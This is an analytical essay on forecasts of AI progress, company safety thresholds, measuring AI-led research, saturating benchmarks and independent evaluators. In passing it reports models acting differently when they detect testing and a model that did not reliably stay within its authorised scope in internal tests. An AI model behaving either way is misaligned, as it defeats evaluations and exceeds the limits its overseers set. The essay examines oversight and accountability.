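The Forecasting Research Institute questions a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best model to score 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

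That result comes from only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, according to a reader's comment below the article. The previous leading models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. With so small a sample, GPT-5.2's true success rate on such problems could be anywhere from about 15 to 58 percent.

Other results support the conclusion, however. In an earlier tournament, participants estimated the probability that AI models would achieve various scores on three tests of mathematics, knowledge and reading. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts assigned probabilities of 21, 25 and 44 percent to the scores that models achieved, while superforecasters assigned 9, 7 and 20 percent. If the three results were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a probability of about 1 in 740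 that all three would occur. But they were not independent, because faster progress would raise all the scores. The results are therefore better evidence of one mistaken belief about the speed of progress than of three separate mistakes.

The panel also forecast METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task a model can complete at a given success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. In spring 2026, experts expected the best horizon at an 80 percent success rate to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), METR reported 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, while the survey was still open.

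In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened and found a similar pattern, including in his own forecasts. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion by July. Company leaders were the main group that expected too much, though only slightly. Todd chose which forecasts to discuss after knowing the results, but he included his own failures, which makes his account more credible.

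Forecasters have not always been too cautious. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of forecasts for 2025. According to the AI Futures Project, participants expected a SWE-bench Verified score of 88 percent by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81 percent. Todd adds that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Experts have mainly underestimated AI's capabilities and revenue, so someone who corrected for this by also expecting larger social effects would have been wrong so far.

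Over the next 20 years, 58 percent of the panel's experts and 70 percent of its superforecasters expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States, compared with 42 percent of the public. About two thirds of both experts and the public expect people to become worse at forming meaningful relationships. But no event will settle whether the overall effect was positive, so nobody can grade these answers as they would a revenue forecast.

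The panel's question about artificial general intelligence is only slightly easier to settle, because the answer depends on when more than half of the panellists agree that AI meets a strict definition. A forecast therefore predicts agreement among experts as well as a technical event. A forecast of the proportion of deliberately wrong recommendations that officials will catch in 2028 would come closer to measuring control, and an auditor could check it.

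### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

AI companies have set their own thresholds, usually levels of capability at which a model needs stronger protection. Anthropic's early Responsible Scaling Policy included an unusually strict response, which was to pause development if a model was about to reach the next level and the company could not put the required protections in place.

Anthropic dropped this pledge in version 3.0, in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive argued that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This concern is reasonable because a careful company that pauses alone may leave the research to less careful ones. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that the company did not lower any protection already in place. It now presents some of the stricter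 protections as recommendations for the whole industry.

A pledge to pause is valuable mainly because it still applies when pausing would hurt the company. Anthropic withdrew its pledge because of competition, which was foreseeable when it made the promise. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outside observers consider this a broken commitment, and that some now give little weight to any company's promises.

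Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The AI Futures Project put the gap between the leading American companies at zero to two months, much less than the three to nine months its scenario had assumed. If that estimate is right, Anthropic may seldom have a large enough lead to meet its condition for pausing.

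Companies can also change their tests faster than outsiders can use them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in its new form on 24 February and had reached version 3.4 by 8 July, the fifth version in under five months. Revisions may correct mistakes or make rules stricter, and the company publishes a list of them. But anyone checking whether it has kept its word must first find out which version applied.

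OpenAI's cyber threshold did lead to action. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level, and it paused any internal work on it that did not meet stronger controls. On 1 September it said Astra was its first model at that level. Two days later it began giving selected customers a version that refuses advanced hacking requests, and reserved the full abilities for a small group of testers.

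Whether this was a success depends on what the threshold was for. It led OpenAI to restrict dangerous abilities, but "Critical" did not mean that a model was too dangerous to release. OpenAI also wrote the threshold, applied it and chose the controls. Later that month, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A threshold based on a model's abilities would not necessarily catch this behaviour.

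### Measuring research done by AI

Anthropic's test for AI research is whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. Applying it requires an estimate of how fast progress would have been without AI. Progress had already shifted to a faster trend in 2024, when AI contributed far less to research, so a faster pace alone cannot show that AI is the cause. More computing power or more staff could also speed up progress.

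In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share had risen from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. This is a large increase, but it does not show how close the company is to its threshold or whether it has already passed it.

The share of research work that Claude leads does not by itself determine how fast research goes. If the 26 percent that Claude leads took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. On the same assumption, Claude would have to lead half the work to double the pace. But Claude may also speed up work that people lead, so the pace could double sooner. Claude could also lead most of the work without doubling the pace, if experiments still had to wait for computing power or if it took on many projects of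 little value.

Direct estimates of AI's help with programming differ on whether it has passed a factor of two. Lifland and colleagues read METR's second trial of programmers as showing that AI made them 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, which is probably an underestimate. Anthropic's own staff gave an average of about 4 in an April 2026 survey, up from 1.25 seven months earlier. Kokotajlo's estimate was 2. Even a reliable figure for programming would not show how much AI speeds up research as a whole, since the AI Futures Project expects a doubling in coding speed to raise overall research speed by much less.

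Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings for its index, and the survey asked employees to judge a benefit that METR's first participants had badly misjudged. If employees exaggerate by the same proportion each time, the trend may still be informative, but the level will be too high, and a threshold of two depends on the level. An outside group could choose a random sample of projects and judge from the records who had led them.

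### When the measure reaches its limit

METR's time horizon seemed to offer a more independent measure, but too few of its tasks are now long enough to show where the most capable models begin to fail. METR estimates that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours half the time, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A score near this limit can therefore show that a model is very capable, but not whether a later model is slightly better or ten times better.

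Adding longer tasks would help only temporarily. If horizons doubled every four months, a set with a limit four times as high would last another eight months. METR would also need skilled people to spend 64 hours on a single task to measure how long it takes. Other tests are also nearing their limits. Todd notes that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, rose from 40 percent at the end of 2025 to 94 percent by September 2026.

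Lifland and colleagues had already lost some confidence in time horizons for another reason. They do not know what horizon would correspond to an AI that could replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would. They now give most weight to estimates of how much AI speeds up programming, which relate more directly to the question but are, in their view, harder to measure. As the more objective test becomes less useful, forecasters are relying more on judgement and on figures from the companies they are trying to assess.

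Tests can also fail without reaching a limit, because some models behave differently when they detect that someone is testing them.

### Moves towards outside judges

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators could see problems that investigators miss when they arrive after an incident. An evaluator already working at OpenAI in June could have asked why the hacking test was continuing after the security alert.

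An evaluator can work inside a company and still lack independence. If she needs daily access, she may worry about losing it, much as the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack worried about future invitations. Anthropic's policy has sections on how to select external reviewers and how much access to give them, and these details matter as much as the promise of a review. An evaluator would be more independent if the company could not dismiss her for an unwelcome finding and if she could publish without its approval.

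Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on 29 September that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. A company that withdrew might damage its reputation, but Anthropic's experience with its pause pledge suggests that competition can outweigh that risk.

Binding rules are taking longer. New York's RAISE Act, which covers the most advanced AI models, takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developer registration begins in November 2026. The regulator will then know which companies to question, but registration alone does not verify what they report. In September 2025, two US senators introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, under which the Department of Energy might evaluate AI systems for loss of control.

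The bill's definition covers any system that operates beyond its intended scope, whether or not it is in ordinary use, which avoids one dispute over the warning levels. It would easily cover the 2026 breaches, but it might also cover a chatbot that was built to answer questions about train times and gave tax advice. A definition this broad lets a regulator begin an inquiry without arguing about categories, though it would be a poor trigger for an automatic shutdown.

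Evaluators inside AI companies could not run the test proposed for the pension office, because the evidence is in the office's payments, not in the developer's records. Public auditors already have access to such evidence, but the audit at the Social Security Administration came only after a senator asked for it. A legislature could instead fix the questions, the date and the required response before an agency automates, while enough experienced staff remain to check the answers.
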